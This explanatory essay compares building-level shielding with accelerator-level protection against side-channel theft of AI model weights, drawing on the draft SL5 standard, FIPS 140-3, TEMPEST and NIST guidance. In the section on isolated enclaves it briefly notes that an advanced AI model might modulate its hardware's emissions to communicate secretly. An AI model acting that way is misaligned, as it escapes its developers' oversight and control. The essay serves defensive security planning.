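The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues turns RAND's highest security level into more specific requirements. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, lists AI labs, data center operators and chip providers among the participants.

Version 0.1 came out in March 2026, and Thiergart and colleagues appear to have updated it in June without changing the version number. Its 43 controls are an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog of security controls. An overlay keeps the catalog's text and adds instructions for a particular use. Version 0.1 concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they chose to.

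The threat model is much more demanding than the one behind FIPS 140. Thiergart and colleagues assume an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion, expertise years ahead of published research, and methods that include side-channel attacks. Their main example of a target is a company close to automating AI research, whose models would be worth more for research than for sale.

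The draft protects research and software as well as weights, so recovering a secret architecture from radio emissions would probably count as a failure. The logic of FIPS 140, by contrast, would treat the architecture as public.

### Isolated zones for weights

The SL5 network has no connection to the outside. Inside it, computers that need direct access to the most sensitive models sit in "Weight Enclaves", which are also isolated from the rest of the network. These computers run only tested and signed code, so researchers can't type in new commands. Each enclave must be in a single building.

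Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so even an intruder who took control of a computer inside would need too long to copy out the weights for them to be useful. Larger amounts of data have to be moved on encrypted disks or similar media. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, a problem Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question.

The limit resembles the leakage budget for weights. Thiergart and colleagues haven't set a figure for that budget, but RAND suggests 5% of the weights' size per year at SL4. For the earlier 800-billion-bit model, that is 40 billion bits a year, or about 1,300 bits per second, compared with one bit per second in the earlier example. RAND also recommends a margin for compression, so 5% looks too generous for a model of this size.

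A limit on network cables doesn't stop signals that leave through the air or the power supply, and malicious software could use those signals on purpose. RAND cites demonstrations in which programs turned a disk cable or a computer's memory connection into a radio transmitter. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might vary its hardware's emissions to communicate secretly. An accelerator that passed a leakage test under normal use could still be vulnerable, because the software could deliberately strengthen the signal.

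### Where the draft relies on FIPS 140-3

Thiergart and colleagues set a FIPS 140-3 level for only one type of equipment, the encryptors that protect network traffic between buildings, which must be validated to at least Level 3. Each connection needs two encryptors in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

This is the kind of product FIPS 140 was designed for, but Level 3 currently includes no leakage test, so the draft gets less side-channel protection than readers might expect from that level. Thiergart and colleagues say that government-certified encryptors, which private companies can't normally buy, meet a higher standard. They leave open whether Level 3 is enough against the attackers they describe.

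A full set of weights shouldn't pass through these encryptors, because enclaves aren't connected to each other and large transfers travel on physical media. For encryption elsewhere, the draft refers to other government frameworks, at least one of which requires FIPS-validated products, but it adds no minimum level of its own. It doesn't set one even for the secure element inside the accelerator, although the keys stored there help protect the weights. Requiring a certified block with masking would be a small addition to the draft and use FIPS 140 where it fits best.

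### Shielded rooms and racks

The draft's approach to emissions draws on the rules for rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. It calls the protected areas Red Zones. Their walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows, and nobody may use wireless devices inside.

Red Zones must follow a TEMPEST standard from 1992. Wall shielding keeps radio signals from escaping, and power conditioning keeps changes in the equipment's electricity use from reaching the outside supply. The draft addresses electromagnetic and power measurements, two of the three side channels in FIPS 140-3, only when they are made by an attacker outside the room.

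Racks that process the most sensitive models also need their own shielding, which must reduce signals by 100 decibels from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Accelerators typically run at one or two gigahertz, so much of their radiation should fall in this range.

A 100-decibel reduction cuts the signal's power to one ten-billionth. Power depends on the square of amplitude, so the signal's amplitude in a recording falls to one part in 100,000. An attacker who averages recordings to remove noise would then need 100,000², or 10 billion, times as many if the noise outside the rack stayed the same.

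The draft's weakness is that, unlike FIPS 140, it lets the company's own security chief or site manager approve the building. Thiergart and colleagues question whether this gives enough assurance. They are also unsure whether racks need the full 100 decibels, and whether to isolate an enclave by rack, room or building.

### What the draft asks of the accelerator

None of the 43 controls sets a limit on leakage from the accelerator itself or requires anyone to measure that leakage. The accelerator must protect its keys, block the host computer from its memory, run only signed code and encrypt its links to other accelerators. These features protect against hostile software and tapped cables.

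The requirement for tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted is the control that comes closest to addressing leakage. A vendor could read it as a reason to add defenses against a nearby probe, but it leaves the choice of defenses to a risk assessment. A sensor that detects someone opening the package wouldn't detect an antenna outside it.

Companies must test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. They check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. A leakage test would fit naturally here, since the company would already have the hardware in a laboratory and could refuse a bad batch.

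Thiergart and colleagues stress that buyers must talk to vendors during chip design. If those early contracts omit leakage limits, a later version of the standard couldn't add them to chips already made. That is a good reason to settle the question now, even if the answer is that shielding is enough.

### NIST's guidance for AI data centers

In July 2026, NIST released a draft of SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, its first analysis of security in AI data centers. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) compare these centers with scientific supercomputers and describe the main threats. They say no established standards exist specifically for securing AI data centers, and they intend their analysis as groundwork for later guidelines.

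Guo and Tomlinson mention side channels only in passing, as a risk when several customers share hardware and as a way to steal login details from the small processors that administrators use to manage servers remotely. These processors also record temperature and power use, so access to their readings should have the same restrictions as access to the power readings discussed earlier.

The short section on accelerators covers two other problems. If a chip doesn't clear its memory between jobs, the next customer may be able to read data from the previous job. Researchers have also corrupted models by disturbing a GPU's memory, which is a type of fault attack. The draft doesn't discuss emissions or TEMPEST.

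Its recommendations include better monitoring, checking every request even from inside the network, and confidential computing. Guo and Tomlinson write that confidential computing keeps data encrypted and isolated, even from the data center's operators. As explained earlier, this doesn't hold inside the arithmetic units, so a reader relying on the draft alone might overestimate the protection.

The gap exists partly because the draft covers only computing and leaves the building, its power and cooling, and its staff to a related project. Both projects could easily omit leakage, because the signal comes from a chip but the simplest defense is in the building's walls. Comments on the draft closed on September 25, 2026, and NIST could still assign leakage to either project.

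NIST is also writing overlays of SP 800-53 for AI systems. Its 2025 concept paper organizes them by how people use or develop AI, for example with agents or fine-tuned models, rather than by hardware, so most of them are unlikely to deal with physical leakage. The overlay for AI developers could cover this leakage with the control for emissions already in SP 800-53. But that control refers to national policies based on government classification, and a private company's weights usually have no classification, so NIST would have to specify which rules apply to them.

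### The case for protecting the building

Governments have long experience with shielding. *Side Channels*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes how the United States and Britain responded when they learned that the Soviet Union was exploiting stray signals from their equipment. They encrypted their most secret messages by hand for a while, then put cipher machines in shielded rooms in vulnerable embassies, which meant they didn't have to wait for a machine that leaked nothing.

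A shielded data center has the same advantage. Its owner can install new accelerators every year without having a laboratory measure each one, and the shielding doesn't slow them down. Shielding also works against unpublished attacks that depend on signals reaching the outside.

Protecting the arithmetic units would take far more power. Suppose the accelerators in a data center use 100 megawatts, half of it for arithmetic. If masking multiplied the energy for arithmetic by 5.5, as in the medical chip described earlier, arithmetic would use 275 megawatts instead of 50, and the total would rise to 325. A data center that couldn't get more electricity could do less than a third as much work as before.

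Shielding also puts the cost on developers with valuable secret models, since a company that runs a public model can use an ordinary building. If vendors built masking into every chip, both would pay for it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5. In RAND's 2024 report, lead author Nevo and colleagues expected that companies would need government help at that level.

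Shielding protects the techniques behind AI models as well as their weights. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), proposes five levels of protection for these techniques, and the top two include isolated facilities with shielding against emissions. An important technique may fit in a short description, so a slow leak that would be harmless for weights could reveal all of it. A shielded room also protects screens and ordinary computers, which a more secure accelerator would not.

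Insiders work inside the shield, so it would not block a probe they placed near a chip. But the published attacks that recovered weights from a GPU with a nearby probe needed access to an exposed chip, and in BarraCUDA the recordings took between one and ten days. The SL5 draft requires two approved people to be present in a Red Zone at all times, and RAND's levels require searches for unauthorized devices. These rules would make it hard to leave a probe in place for long. They also protect against employees who try to steal weights in easier ways.

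### The case for protecting the accelerator

Many accelerators operate outside guarded buildings, in cameras, cars and medical devices, or on the premises of companies that run a developer's model. The attacker may own the device, so only protection inside it can help.

Shared clouds are a second gap, because a customer running software on the same machine is already past the physical barriers and needs no antenna. RAND avoids this by requiring separate machines for weights at SL3 and a separate room at SL4, but many companies can't afford that. Guo and Tomlinson expect data centers to divide single accelerators among several customers to use them fully. The fixed timing and restricted power readings discussed earlier would protect these customers, and a vendor can sometimes add them with an update.

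Even in a well-guarded building, people have to reach the hardware. Guo and Tomlinson say that parts in the largest AI data centers fail daily, and sometimes hourly. Each repair may mean opening a shielded rack and letting technicians near the accelerators, so even a shield that works perfectly when closed may be open for a good deal of time. Masking doesn't depend on the rack being closed.

RAND's own rules support a second defense. They require two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if the others fail completely. The shielded racks in the SL5 draft back up the shielded walls, but both depend on the same company's construction, maintenance and guards, and a person who gets a probe inside the rack has bypassed both. An accelerator that resisted close measurement would add a layer that didn't depend on the building.

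Device protection could also reach more users, because a vendor pays to design a protected security block once and then includes it in every chip it sells, while each company that relies on a shielded building has to construct, inspect and staff its own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that measures at their top two levels would change how organizations work and might be impossible without government support, so smaller developers are unlikely to adopt them.

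| | Protecting the building | Protecting the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Main costs | Construction, guards and slower work | Chip area, energy and design time |
| Who pays first | The data center's owner or the AI developer | The chip vendor, then its customers |
| Adding it later | Possible, but slow | Mostly impossible, apart from updates |
| Insiders near the chip | Covered only by guards, searches and rules | Covered if the defense withstands close measurement |
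| Other customers on the machine | Not covered | Covered for timing and power readings |
| Accelerators outside guarded sites | Not covered | Covered |

Thiergart and colleagues warn that developers can't add secure facilities at short notice, and new chip features also take years. A developer that starts with the building can still improve part of it later, for example by replacing ordinary racks with shielded ones. Once a developer has bought accelerators that leak, it can only shield, move or replace them.

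For a frontier model in a dedicated data center, the building's physical security looks like the better first investment. Published attacks don't yet justify masked arithmetic at that scale, and walls and guards also protect against many other threats. In shared clouds and on devices in the field, the protection has to be built into the accelerator, so a scheme like FIPS 140 is more useful there.

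### Using a leakage test to choose the shielding

A leakage test could also help the building's designers. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether racks need the full 100 decibels, partly because that depends on how strongly accelerators leak. A laboratory could measure that leakage with the tests described earlier.

Suppose the laboratory needs N recordings to detect the weights' influence without a shield, at the distance where an attacker might place an antenna. The developer wants that number to rise to M. If the noise stays the same, the required shielding is

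shielding in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(M / N)

If N is 1 million and the developer chooses 10 trillion for M, the ratio is 10 million and the rack needs 70 decibels. An accelerator that goes through its whole model 50 times a second would take more than 6,000 years to produce 10 trillion recordings. An attacker who could record 1,000 such accelerators separately would need only about six years, so a developer with that many accelerators might choose a higher M.

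The developer would need a margin for better equipment and for software that deliberately strengthens the signal. Still, this approach would replace a general military specification with one based on the hardware in the rack. It would also give vendors a reason to reduce leakage without masking anything, because a chip that needed 10 decibels less shielding could go into a cheaper rack.
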